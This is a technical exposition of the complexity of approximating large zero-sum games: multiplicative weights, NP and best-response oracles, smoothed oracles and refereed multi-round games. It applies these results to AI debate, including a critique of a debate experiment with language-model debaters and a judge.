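| Round | Probability of hiding 1 | Probability of hiding 2 | Guess "1" earns | Guess "2" earns | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
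| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | "1" |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.707 | 0.586 | "1" |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | "1" (a tie) |
| 4 | 0.261 | 0.739 | 0.631 | 0.739 | "2" |
| 5 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.707 | 0.586 | "1" |

The row player reaches the optimal mixture in round 3, overshoots it in round 4, and from round 5 on repeats rounds 2 to 4. The mixtures never converge, but their averages over one cycle are optimal or nearly so. The row player hides 1 with an average probability of 0.336, close to the optimal 1/3, and the column player guesses "1" in two rounds out of three, which is exactly optimal.

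Freund and Schapire proved that this works in every game. If β is 1/(1 + √(2 ln n/T)), then over T rounds the row player loses at most 3√(T ln n) more in total than the best fixed strategy would have lost against the same replies. Per round, the excess is at most

ε = 3√(ln n / T).

Both players' average strategies are therefore ε-optimal. Each best reply earns at least v, so the row player's average loss is at least v. That average is at most ε above what the best fixed row would have lost, so every row loses at least v − ε against the column player's average strategy. Some row player's strategy loses at most v against that same average strategy, so the row player's average loss is at most v + ε. Playing one column in every round would have earned no more than the best replies did, so every column earns at most v + ε against the row player's average strategy.

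In the token game, ε = 0.1 requires about 9.7 million rounds, 18 times the length of the list in the existence theorem. The corresponding β is about 0.955, so losing a full point in a round cuts a row's weight by 4.5 per cent before rescaling.

### Running the method on a circuit

The method as described keeps a probability for every row, and the token game has about 10^4,699 rows. Fortnow and colleagues avoid writing these probabilities down. A row's weight depends only on its total loss against the columns played so far, which the payoff circuit can compute for any row when needed. The circuit and the list of past columns therefore fully describe the current mixture, and after a million rounds the list is a million messages long.

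To draw a row from the mixture, the algorithm in effect holds a lottery in which each row has a number of tickets proportional to its weight. By round 3 of the guessing game, hiding 1 has a total loss of 2 and hiding 2 has a total loss of 1, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/2, and hiding 1 gets one ticket while hiding 2 gets two. A large game has too many tickets to list, but the algorithm can quickly check whether a given ticket is valid. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank showed how to use an NP oracle to draw uniformly from any set whose members can be checked quickly. Their method splits the set at random into groups small enough that the algorithm can list all of one group with the oracle's help.

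The algorithm next looks for a good reply to the mixture. Computing a column's exact expected payoff would involve every row, so the algorithm samples some rows and finds the column that does best against them. The sample must be large enough for its averages to be accurate for all columns at once, and by Hoeffding's inequality its size needs to grow only with ln m. The algorithm queries the NP oracle on whether any column earns a total of at least w against the sample, and adjusts w until it finds the highest total. It then identifies a column with that total by halving the range of candidates with each query, which takes about 15,610 queries in the token game.

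If a reply found in this way falls short of the best one by a small amount σ, the final error grows by at most σ. An oracle that returned only best replies could do this step but not the sampling, and researchers have proved lower bounds on the running time of algorithms that have only such an oracle.

After the last round, the replies form a list of columns. The algorithm then samples a list of rows from the row player's average mixture and estimates the value as u. Any of its random samples may be unrepresentative, so it checks the result. If the permitted error is δ, it asks the NP oracle whether any column earns more than u + δ/2 against the list of rows, and whether any row holds the list of columns below u − δ/2. If either exists, the algorithm reports failure. If neither does, the value is within δ/2 of u and each list is δ-optimal, regardless of how the algorithm obtained the lists.

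The full algorithm needs more rounds than the basic bound suggests, because sampling, replying and estimating each use up part of the permitted error. With the constants in the published proof, reaching an overall error of 0.1 in the token game takes about 1.4 billion rounds.

This isn't a practical method for arbitrary circuits, because no one has an NP oracle. But it implies that if P equalled NP, an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm could approximate the value of every succinct zero-sum game and find good strategies. Computing the exact value would still take exponential time.

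### A good mixture without a winning message

When one side has an unbeatable message, the algorithm returns a list of messages that wins almost all the time against anything the opponent submits, but the list may not include the unbeatable message. Finding that message looks much harder. Fortnow (2025) proves in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P* that the task is equivalent to TFNP^NP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and for which an algorithm with an NP oracle can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

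The proof turns any such search problem into a game. The yes side submits a proposed solution and a transcript of the check. The transcript lists each formula that the checking algorithm would send to the oracle and marks it as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. For every formula marked satisfiable, the yes side includes a satisfying assignment. The no side picks one formula and submits an assignment for it. The yes side wins if the transcript ends in acceptance, all its assignments satisfy their formulas, and the no side has not satisfied a formula marked unsatisfiable.

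A message with a true solution and an honest transcript is unbeatable. Conversely, an unbeatable message can't contain a false entry, because some reply would expose it, so its solution must be correct. Since a solution always exists, the yes side can always win. Both players therefore know in advance that the value is 1, and the only difficulty is finding an unbeatable message.

The multiplicative-weights algorithm still finds a nearly optimal mixed strategy for this game, which picks at random from a list of messages. Every message on the list could contain a false entry, as long as no single objection refutes more than a small share of them. The strategy works only if the opponent has to object before seeing the message, because an opponent who could read it first and find the satisfying assignment might win every time.

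If there were a general way to find unbeatable messages by asking which side has one, Cai's result would put every problem in both Σ2p and Π2p into ZPP^NP, which nobody knows how to do. Fortnow states that the results are his own but that the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated most of the paper, which *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) presents as a case study. The proof is short enough to check by hand.

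### Removing the randomness

Fortnow and colleagues show that if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could approximate the value, then some problems in EXP^NP would have no polynomial-size circuits. EXP^NP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle. Almost everyone expects this circuit lower bound to hold, but proving it is an old open problem.

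Suppose, for contradiction, that every problem in EXP^NP had polynomial-size circuits. By earlier theorems of Buhrman and Homer and of Babai, Fortnow and Lund, EXP^NP would then equal MA, which lies in S2p. The deterministic algorithm would place S2p in P^NP, so EXP^NP would equal P^NP. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem for machines with an NP oracle. The result gives reason to expect that a deterministic algorithm will be hard to find, but it is not evidence that none exists.

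Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, remove the randomness by using a different oracle that estimates how many inputs satisfy a given circuit to within a factor of two. Their procedure starts with all possible messages for both sides and estimates which side wins more of the pairings. It then builds, one bit at a time, a message for that side that beats more than a quarter of the opponent's remaining messages. It adds the new message to that side's list, removes the opponent's messages that this one beats, and repeats with those that remain.

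The procedure ends when one side has no messages left. The other side's list then contains a winning answer to every opposing message. No reply can strike out an unbeatable message, so a side that has one can't run out, and the surviving list belongs to the side that is right. Each step removes more than a quarter of the remaining pairings, so messages of a and b bits take at most 3(a + b) + 1 steps. Two messages of 1,000 tokens take at most about 94,000 steps.

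The surviving list is weaker than a good mixed strategy, because only one message on it has to beat a given opposing message. But it is enough to decide every problem in promise-S2p. The same method approximates the value of any succinct zero-sum game when applied to the game in which each side submits a list of moves, with a binary search over the threshold u.

Hirsch and Volkovich also show that if a deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle could do the approximate counting, S2p would equal P^NP. The question for games now reduces to whether that kind of counting needs randomness, which theorists have long studied. The paper is a preprint, and they report using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in most stages of the work and verifying the content themselves.

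Because of recent circuit lower bounds, a deterministic algorithm would have a stronger consequence now than it would have had in 2008. Chen, Hirahara and Ren, and then Li, proved in 2024 that the exponential-time version of S2p contains problems that require circuits nearly as large as any problem can need. If S2p equalled P^NP, the same bound would hold for exponential time with an NP oracle.

### Values close to zero

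An error of 0.01 is small when a game's value is 0.5, but too large for the estimate to be useful when the value is 0.001. If the payoff is the probability of a serious failure, an estimate to within 0.01 can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion. It is then natural to require a multiplicative approximation, meaning an estimate between (1 − ε)v and (1 + ε)v, where v is the value and ε is a fixed number below 1.

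Fortnow and colleagues prove that approximating the value to within a multiplicative factor is Π2p-hard. Such an estimate is 0 exactly when the value is 0, so the problem is hard if detecting a value of 0 is hard. Any question of the form "is there, for every y, a z that works?" can be turned into a game in which the row player chooses y, the column player chooses z, and the payoff to the column player is 1 if z works for y and 0 otherwise. If the answer is "no", the row player can choose a y for which no z works, so the value is 0. If the answer is "yes", a column player who chooses z uniformly at random wins with probability at least 2^(−|z|), where |z| is the number of bits in z, so the value is positive.

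Short lists don't help here. In the game of hiding a 100-bit number, the value is 2^−100, and a player who wants to lose at most twice that must spread the hiding places over at least 2^99 numbers.

Fortnow and colleagues observe that an algorithm of Luby and Nisan solves the multiplicative problem with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Nobody knows whether it is also in the polynomial hierarchy. If it were in Σ2p, the hierarchy would collapse to that level, which most theorists consider unlikely. Unless this happens, multiplicative approximation is strictly harder than additive approximation.

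The hardness proof depends on values that may be exponentially small. When the value is known to be at least one in a thousand, an additive error of one in ten thousand is a relative error of at most 10 per cent. In the token game, the bound on ε then gives about 9.7 trillion rounds, though this number grows only polynomially with the length of the messages.

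## What a best-response oracle does and does not make possible

Developers have no NP oracle, but they can freeze one debater and train the other against it, which yields something close to a best response if the training goes well. Training each new debater against its predecessors is then a natural way to look for an equilibrium. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) shows that even with instant, exact best responses, an algorithm that relies on them needs time of order √N in the worst case to approximate the value of a game with N strategies on each side. For the token game of the previous section, √N is more than 10^2,349.

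### A bound on time

Hazan and Koren's players don't know the rule behind the payoff table, but they can look up single entries and call a best-response oracle. A player gives the oracle a mixed strategy for the opponent, written as a list of pure strategies with their probabilities, and the oracle returns the pure strategy that does best against it. Each call takes one step, plus the time to write the list.

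Finding an ε-optimal pair of strategies takes time of order N/ε² with lookups alone, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hazan and Koren's algorithm uses the oracle to reduce this to order √N/ε². They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better, because on some games any algorithm needs at least order √N/log³N steps to get within 1/4 of the value with probability above 2/3.

They prove a similar bound for a single player in a repeated game. The player's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the player's own total payoff. No algorithm can guarantee regret below 1/2 per round on average in less than order √N total time.

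This bound limits running time, though later work sometimes misstates it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who apply these ideas to debate, describe it as a lower bound of order √N on the regret of any efficient algorithm. But regret over T rounds can't exceed T, which may be far less than √N, and the multiplicative weights algorithm keeps regret to order √(T ln N) if the player has time to update N weights. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) restates the bound correctly.

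### A hill with one summit

The proof uses a hill-climbing game. Each d-bit string has a height, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Only one string, the summit, has no higher neighbour. An algorithm that can only look up heights needs on the order of 2^(d/2)/d² lookups in the worst case to tell whether the summit's height is even or odd. Aldous showed this in 1983, and Aaronson later proved it more sharply.

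In the game, each player picks a string. The row player loses 1 to the column player if its string is lower, and 0 otherwise, except that if both pick the summit, it loses 1/4 when the summit's height is even and 3/4 when the height is odd. Both players do best to pick the summit, so the value of the game is 1/4 or 3/4, and a good enough approximation of it shows whether the height is even or odd.

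The best-response oracle is little help here, because it can answer any call by checking only the listed strings and their neighbours and returning the highest. If the summit is on the list, it is the best response. Otherwise the highest listed string has a higher neighbour, which beats the entire list. Each listed string therefore reveals at most d + 1 heights, so an algorithm that lists far fewer than 2^(d/2)/d³ strings can't have learned enough heights to find the summit. A developer who trained players this way would see each new player beat all the earlier ones, but the latest player might still be far from the summit.

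Random guessing shortens the climb. The best of √N strings drawn at random typically has only about √N strings above it, so reaching the top takes about √N more steps. Hazan and Koren's general algorithm works in much the same way. It samples about √N strategies at random, then tracks each strategy that becomes the best in hindsight.

In the second example, the difficulty comes from an opponent that keeps changing its strategy. There are N = 10,000 strategies in 100 numbered blocks of 100, with one good strategy hidden at random in each block. The opponent plays the good strategy of block 1 in round 1, that of block 2 in round 2, and so on. The player loses 1 in each round unless its own strategy is good and comes from the same block as the opponent's or a later one. The good strategy of block 100 would never lose. But after each round, the oracle can correctly return the strategy the opponent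 has just played, because that strategy would not have lost any round so far, even though it will lose the next one. The player has to find a later good strategy by trial and error, which takes a number of lookups proportional to √N.

If the opponent drew its moves from a fixed distribution, the player could collect a sample whose size grows only with ln N, call the oracle once, and do nearly as well as possible from then on.

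Oded Goldreich, a complexity theorist, points out that the lower bound is on the total length of the lists given to the oracle, and that it may not hold for the number of calls. In the hill game, a single call is enough if it lists every string, because the summit is the only best reply to the uniform mixture. This could matter for training, because a language model that samples its words gives some probability to every possible text. A debater trained against it therefore faces an enormous mixture that nobody has to write down. But training only uses the texts that the opponent actually produces. Against the uniform mixture in the hill game, the summit's payoff is only about 1/N higher than the second-highest string's, which is too small a difference to detect with any realistic number of samples.

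### Why an NP oracle can do more

The √N bound doesn't apply to the previous section's algorithm, which finds good strategies in time polynomial in ln N. That algorithm starts from the payoff circuit, which Hazan and Koren's players never see, and can ask the NP oracle about it. For example, if a small circuit computes the heights on the hill, then "is there a string higher than h?" is an NP question, which the NP oracle can answer but a best-response oracle doesn't accept. Binary search over h then finds the summit's height in about as many questions as the height has bits.

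The two oracles also differ in how they can help with sampling. Fortnow and colleagues' lottery works because a query to the NP oracle can include the payoff circuit, which determines how many tickets each strategy gets. A best-response oracle, given the same past moves, returns only the most likely strategy in the multiplicative-weights mixture, with no information about how the rest of the probability is spread.

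The √N bound would hold even if P = NP, because it depends on how much of an unseen table the oracle's answers reveal, not on how hard those answers are to compute.

### Adding noise before choosing

A small change to the oracle removes the √N barrier. Let G(i) be the total payoff that strategy i would have earned against the opponent's moves so far. Chen and colleagues call the ordinary best-response oracle "pure", since it returns the i with the largest G(i). A smooth oracle returns the i with the largest

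G(i) + r(i),

where r(i) is a random bonus, drawn independently for each of the N strategies.

Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, an algorithm that Kalai and Vempala analysed in 2005, calls the smooth oracle once per round and plays whatever it returns. Suppose the bonuses have a typical size of 1/η. Two effects then contribute to the regret:

- The bonuses can make a worse strategy look best. The largest of N such bonuses is about ln N/η, so this costs at most about that much over the whole game.
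- The player has to choose before seeing the current round's payoffs. But one round changes each total by at most 1, which is small next to bonuses of size 1/η. Seeing the payoffs in advance would therefore change the player's choice with probability of order η, and not seeing them costs order ηT over T rounds.

A larger η reduces the first term of the regret bound and increases the second. The two balance at η = √(ln N/T), which gives regret of order √(T ln N). If both players of a zero-sum game use the algorithm, their average play is ε-optimal after on the order of ln N/ε² rounds.

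If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the smooth oracle does exactly the sampling that the pure oracle could not. It picks strategy i with probability proportional to e^(ηG(i)), which is the multiplicative-weights mixture. In the guessing game of the previous section, hiding 1 had lost 1 after the first round and hiding 2 had lost 1/2. If we add Gumbel noise of scale 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, to each total and pick the better one, we hide 1 with probability 0.414, the same as in the table there.

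Noise also helps with the 100 blocks. After t rounds, the good strategies from block t onwards all have perfect records, and the pure oracle may always return the one about to lose. Once the 9,900 worthless strategies have fallen far enough behind, the smooth oracle spreads its choice over the good ones, most of which will keep winning for many rounds.

| What the players can use | Cost of an ε-optimal pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors |
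|---|---|
| Payoff lookups | N/ε² steps |
| Lookups and a pure oracle | √N/ε² steps |
| A smooth oracle | ln N/ε² rounds, with one call per player in each |
| The payoff circuit and an NP oracle | Polynomial in ln N and 1/ε |

### What the noise would require

The third row of the table assumes that each call to the smooth oracle takes one step. In the token game, the oracle would have to account for about 10^4,699 independent bonuses. With the 9.7 million rounds that multiplicative weights needs in this game for ε = 0.1, the bonuses are Gumbel noise with a scale of about 22. The bonus would be below 100 for 99% of texts, but the largest would be about 235,000.

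A pseudorandom function could compute the bonus of any text on demand, so nobody has to store the bonuses. The difficulty is finding the text with the highest total of payoff and bonus. Changing one word of a text would give it an unrelated bonus, so improving a text step by step doesn't work, and a search that can only test texts one at a time may have to test a large share of them. An NP oracle could find the best text, because a small circuit can compute both the payoffs and the pseudorandom bonuses.

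A pure oracle can't simulate a smooth one in general, because it only accepts lists of opponent moves, and there may be no moves whose payoffs resemble the random bonuses. Some games do have such moves. Suppose a strategy is a route through a road network, and its travel time is the sum of the delays on its roads. The number of routes can be exponential in the number of roads, but adding a random delay to each road is enough, and an ordinary route planner can handle those delays. Kalai and Vempala's method is efficient for problems with this additive structure. It would suit debate if the judge's score were a sum over a manageable number of features of the argument, but there is no reason to expect a human judge to score that way.

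An alternative is to train a model to produce the mixture directly, using an entropy bonus that rewards it for keeping its outputs varied. If the reward for a text is its total payoff G and the entropy bonus has weight 1/η, the optimal model gives each text a probability proportional to e^(ηG), just as Gumbel noise would. But training is not guaranteed to get close to that optimum.

### Noise in debates between language models

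*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen et al., ICML workshop, 2024) proposes the smooth oracle as a model of what AI debaters can do. Its main theorem concerns internal regret, how much a player could have gained by replacing one strategy with another every time they played it. Low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, which matters in games that are not zero-sum. Debate is zero-sum, so low ordinary regret is enough.

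Their algorithm chooses among rules of the form "whenever you would play i, play j instead". In each round, it calls a smooth oracle for such rules about T ln T times with fresh noise each time, and averages the results. It then solves a small linear program to find a mixed strategy that the averaged rule leaves unchanged, and plays it. The player's regret is therefore only the regret from choosing rules, which Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader keeps low. Both kinds of regret are of order √(T ln N), and each round takes time polynomial in T.

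Chen and colleagues did not run this algorithm in their experiments. They used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k for both debaters and the judge, in December 2023 and January 2024. They took 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters saw the passage. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave a probability for each answer.

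They compared four settings:

| Setting | Judge's probabilities, as shown to the debaters | Debaters' choice of words |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unchanged | Always the most likely |
| Reward noise | Shifted at random, with standard deviation 0.2 | Always the most likely |
| Debater sampling | Unchanged | Sampled at temperature 0.8 |
| Combined | Shifted at random | Sampled at temperature 0.8 |

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy settings than in the control, but the difference was statistically significant only in the combined setting (p = 0.045, one-tailed). That setting also significantly reduced the share of debates without a verdict, including ties (p = 0.035). With 100 questions per setting, a p-value of 0.045 corresponds to a gain of at most about 12 percentage points. The gain would not be significant at 0.017, the threshold that a standard correction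 for three comparisons requires.

Chen and colleagues regard the results as consistent with their theory, but neither kind of noise matches the smooth oracle. The reward noise is one number per debater in each round, and in the theory, adding the same number to every strategy leaves the best one unchanged. The guarantee depends on each strategy having its own bonus. Sampling words at a temperature amounts to adding Gumbel noise to the model's scores for the next word, not to the payoffs of complete arguments. The debaters also did not learn from one debate to the next.

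A simpler explanation is that randomness stops debaters from repeating themselves. In the sample transcript from the control setting, each debater announces "another quote" in each of the last three rounds but gives the same one. In the transcript for the same question with reward noise, the debaters have swapped answers, and the judge again sides with Debater A. Two transcripts can't establish a bias toward Debater A, but they suggest that the judge was weak enough for small changes in the set-up to matter. Stronger models may repeat themselves less, and the gain could then disappear.

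### When few strategies are worth playing

Most texts of 1,000 tokens are gibberish, and a debater should be able to ignore them. Buzaglo and colleagues formalize this by assuming a hidden set of r good strategies. Every strategy in the set earns at least 1 against any move by the opponent, and every other strategy earns at most ρ, a constant below 1.

In such a game, a pure oracle is enough to find good strategies. The player keeps a short list and adds the oracle's best reply whenever it is new. Strategies outside the hidden set earn too little to be best replies, so the list grows by at most r strategies. The resulting regret bound is of order √(T r³ log r) and doesn't depend on N. It holds even for swap regret, a stricter measure that allows a different replacement for each strategy. Buzaglo and colleagues use a smooth oracle so that the player also has low ordinary regret in games without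 a hidden set.

Their first algorithm, as published, adds strategies only during the first log T rounds. If an opponent makes a second good strategy attractive after that, regret can grow in proportion to T. Letting the algorithm add strategies throughout the game fixes this.

The bound is useful only if T is larger than r³, and in debate r may still be enormous. If a debater had just two sensible choices for each of 1,000 tokens, there would be about 10^301 good arguments. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether language models face games of this kind.

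*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a different reason to train debaters to minimise regret. It studies what a learner can gain from two debaters, one of whom proposes and the other responds. In one of its examples, if the responder aims to minimise worst-case loss, all its strategies are equally good, even repeating the prediction it was shown, so the learner can make many mistakes. If the debaters minimise regret instead, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, whatever the inputs. The responder's regret grows only in rounds where it had a better response available, so it isn't penalised for losing when the proposal can't be refuted.

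## Games of several rounds: open moves, hidden moves and memory

The algorithms in the last two sections assume strategies of moderate length, such as a text of 1,000 tokens. When players can reply to each other, a pure strategy is a complete plan with an entry for each possible history, so it grows with every round. If Alice and Bob take turns sending ten-bit messages, Bob's plan for his first reply has 1,024 entries, his plan for the second has about a million, and his plan for the tenth has 2^100. A small program can compute the replies in some plans as Bob needs them, but most plans have no such short description, because there are far more plans than short programs. A mixed strategy can be even longer, because it may need a probability for each of these plans. Feigenbaum points out that its length can be doubly exponential in the length of the input.

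The approximation results are then of little use. If Alice sends one 100-bit message and Bob replies with another, the theorem on short lists still holds, but at ε = 0.1 it gives Alice a list of about 4 × 10^33 messages, which is longer than a list of all possible 100-bit messages.

How hard it is to solve a game of several rounds depends on what the players see and remember. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, distinguish several cases. A player with perfect information sees and remembers every move. A player with perfect recall may miss some of the opponent's moves but remembers everything they knew or did, while a player with imperfect recall may forget some of it.

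### Open moves

Alice argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and Bob argues that it is "no". They take turns writing messages that both can read, and a polynomial-time judge then picks the winner. The number of messages and their length are polynomial in the length of the question. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that games of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

One half of the proof is an algorithm that finds the winner with a polynomial amount of memory. Suppose Alice chooses a bit x, Bob then chooses y, and Alice chooses z. Alice wins if

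(x OR y) AND (y ≠ z).

The algorithm first tries x = 0. If Bob answers y = 0, Alice loses with either value of z, so x = 0 is a losing move and the algorithm doesn't need to check Bob's other answer. It erases this line of play and tries x = 1. Alice can now answer y = 0 with z = 1 and y = 1 with z = 0, so she wins whatever Bob does.

At any moment, the algorithm stores only the line of play it is examining and, for each level, whether it has found a winning move there. For a game of 100 messages with 100 bits each, that takes little more than a kilobyte, plus the judge's working memory. But the running time is enormous, because there are 2^10,000 lines of play. Li and colleagues show that the method still works if applying the rules of the game takes exponential time, provided it needs only polynomial memory.

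For the other half of the proof, we turn any computation with limited memory into a game. A program with s bits of memory can pass through at most 2^s states before it repeats one, so if it ever accepts, it does so within 2^s steps. Alice claims it accepts and states what the memory contains halfway through the run. Bob chooses the half he doubts. Alice then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and they continue until only one step is in dispute, which the judge checks.

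If the program accepts, Alice can tell the truth throughout and the last step will be correct. If it doesn't, Bob can always keep the dispute on a false claim, because at least one half of every false claim is false. For a program with 1,000 bits of memory, about 1,000 rounds are enough to settle a dispute over a run of up to 2^1,000 steps.

This game is essentially a debate, and the PSPACE theorem of Irving, Christiano and Amodei applies the same correspondence to AI systems.

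*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) reviews how the complexity of a game depends on the number of rounds. A fixed number of messages gives a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. With one statement and one reply, the question is whether some statement survives every reply, which is a Σ2p question. If a game can go on for exponentially many moves on a board of polynomial size, the class rises to EXP. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an N-by-N board is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can determine the winner from every position.

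Approximation doesn't help when moves are open. If there is no element of chance, one of the two players has a winning strategy, so the value is either 0 or 1 and even a rough estimate reveals which. Feigenbaum surveys several variations that leave the class at PSPACE:

- Papadimitriou replaced Bob with a player who tosses coins. Alice should then be able to win with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the answer is "yes".
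- In Arthur–Merlin games, Bob also tosses coins, but Alice's best probability of winning must be at least 2/3 for "yes" and at most 1/3 for "no".
- Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor let the judge toss O(log n) coins and read only a constant number of bits of the transcript, because the players encode their moves in a way that makes errors easy to detect.

If Alice's opponent chooses moves by tossing coins, it is PSPACE-hard to tell whether Alice can win with certainty or only with probability below 2^(−n^ε), where n is the number of moves and ε is any constant below 1. For 10,000 moves and ε = 1/2, this bound is 2^−100.

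### Hidden moves

Evaluating one line at a time requires the players to know where they are in the game. A small card game shows what goes wrong when they don't. Alice and Bob each put one coin in the pot, and Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She can give up the pot or bet another coin. If she bets, Bob can give up the pot or match the bet. If he matches it, Alice wins if her card is high and Bob wins if it is low.

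If Bob could see the card, he would give up against a high card and match against a low one. Alice would then bet only with a high card, and she would win one coin as often as she lost one, so the value would be 0. If Bob can't see the card, his best reply depends on how often Alice bluffs. Alice's best strategy is to bet with every high card and a third of the low cards, and Bob's is to match two thirds of her bets. The value to Alice is then a third of a coin.

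An algorithm can't work out Bob's reply in the low-card branch and then discard it, because he has to match with the same probabilities in the high-card branch. Those probabilities also depend on the rest of the tree.

Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, provided both players have perfect recall. It does this by describing a mixed strategy by the probabilities of a player's own sequences of moves, not of complete plans. If the deck in the card game had 1,000 different cards, Alice would have 2^1,000 pure strategies, since she would have to decide for each card whether to bet, but only 2,000 sequences of the form "bet with card 17" or "give up with card 17".

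Whenever a player has to move, the probabilities of the possible continuations must add up to the probability of the player's sequence so far, which is a linear constraint. The chance of reaching a given end of the game is a product of three numbers, one for Alice's sequence, one for Bob's and one for the cards. So if we fix Bob's strategy, Alice's expected payoff is linear in her probabilities, and optimal play is the solution of a linear program about as large as the game tree. This needs perfect recall, which guarantees that a player who can't tell two positions apart has made the same earlier moves in both. Otherwise there would be no single earlier sequence whose probability the continuations must add up to.

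A game with polynomially many messages has an exponentially large tree, so the algorithm takes exponential time. Any problem such a game can decide is therefore in EXP.

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the corresponding protocols as refereed games. The judge exchanges private messages with each player, tosses coins that neither can see, and then decides who is right. According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that refereed games with polynomially many rounds decide exactly EXP, even if the value must be at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

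*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that the proof of the lower bound uses arithmetization, which rewrites logical formulas as polynomials. For example, "x AND y" becomes xy, and "NOT x" becomes 1 − x. Two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If a player submits a false polynomial of degree 100 and the judge tests it at a point chosen at random from a billion, the judge misses the error with probability at most one in ten million.

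Feige and Kilian's result implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a value of at least 2/3 from one of at most 1/3 in every refereed game with many rounds. This holds whether or not P equals NP, because P and EXP differ. In one-shot games, by contrast, a polynomial-time approximation algorithm would exist if P equalled NP.

### One private question

Feige and Kilian also proved that refereed games with a single round decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The judge sends each player a private question, receives their answers and gives a verdict. With open moves, games need polynomially many rounds to reach PSPACE, so private questions can replace a long debate.

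This is consistent with the much lower class, promise-S2p, for approximating games in which each side sends one message without being asked a question. A pure strategy in those games is a single message, so the judge can check a list of them. With a 100-bit question, a pure strategy is a table of 2^100 answers, which is too long to include in such a list.

An approximation algorithm can still run in polynomial memory. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) uses the multiplicative-weights method for a more general game with two players on each side. In the simplest version, with one player on each side, the algorithm keeps a separate mixture of answers for each question and updates all of them at every step. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of answers but doesn't depend on the number of questions. For answers of 1,000 tokens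 and ε = 0.1, the earlier bound of about 9.7 million steps applies whether the judge has ten possible questions or 2^100.

The table of mixtures is far too large to store, so the algorithm recomputes each entry it needs from those of the previous steps, which it recomputes in turn. This takes an enormous amount of time, but the memory grows only with the number of steps. Gutoski says that optimising over tables seems to work only with one question and one answer, because it isn't clear how to keep the errors small in longer games. He says the exact complexity class is an open question for refereed games with any fixed number of turns from three upwards.

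Extra rounds can also reduce the number of bits exchanged. Kol and Raz study two competing provers who disagree about the output of a circuit with s gates and depth d, where the depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Their r-round protocol exchanges about d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a power of log s. For a circuit of depth one million, d^(1/r) is one million with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

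### Players who forget

A judge can learn more from a player who forgets earlier rounds. Suppose Alice claims that a long logical formula has a satisfying assignment. The formula is a list of n clauses such as "x OR NOT y OR z", and a satisfying assignment makes at least one part of every clause true. The judge picks a clause at random and asks Alice which part of it is true. The judge then names only the variable in that part and asks whether it is true or false. Alice wins if her two answers agree.

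If Alice remembers the first question, she can always make her second answer fit. If she forgets it, her answers to the second question form one fixed assignment, because she can base them only on the variable's name. When no satisfying assignment exists, at least one clause must then fail, so she wins with probability at most 1 − 1/n. Li and colleagues use this construction, from von Stengel and Forges, to show that a forgetful player makes a game NP-hard even when its whole tree is available. Koller and Megiddo had already proved such a result in 1992. They also showed that a forgetful player who randomises afresh at each move may need irrational probabilities to play optimally.

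If the formula is exponentially long but a small circuit can compute any clause on request, the same game extends to NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The judge never reads the whole proof, but because Alice cannot coordinate her answers, she must answer as if one fixed proof existed.

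With an exponentially long formula, a 1/n chance of catching her is far too small to be useful, but more elaborate encodings widen the gap. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that if only the "yes" side has imperfect recall, the games decide exactly NEXP, in both the exact and the approximate model. If only the "no" side has imperfect recall, they decide exactly coNEXP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs.

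A forgetful player is equivalent to a team whose members can't talk to each other. Gutoski notes that separating two cooperating provers raises the power of an ordinary interactive proof from PSPACE to NEXP, even if the judge asks each only one question. With language models, a developer can create this kind of forgetting by asking the second question to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the first question.

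Forbidding players to randomize can also make a game harder to solve. Li and colleagues prove that, in games with compact rules, chance moves and perfect recall for both players, it is NEXP-complete to decide what a player can guarantee with a pure strategy. The linear program solves the corresponding problem for mixed strategies in exponential time by searching for probabilities, but there is no linear program for searching through complete plans, as pure strategies require.

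### More powerful protocols are harder to play

The table below gives the class of problems each kind of game decides when the judge runs in polynomial time. As before, the exact model has a single threshold of 1/2, and the approximate model has a gap between 1/3 and 2/3.

| What the players see and remember | Exact model | Approximate model |
|---|---|---|
| One message each at the same time, without questions | EXP | promise-S2p |
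| Open moves in turn, over polynomially many rounds (debate) | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| One private question and one answer each | EXP | PSPACE |
| Private messages over polynomially many rounds, with perfect recall | EXP | EXP |
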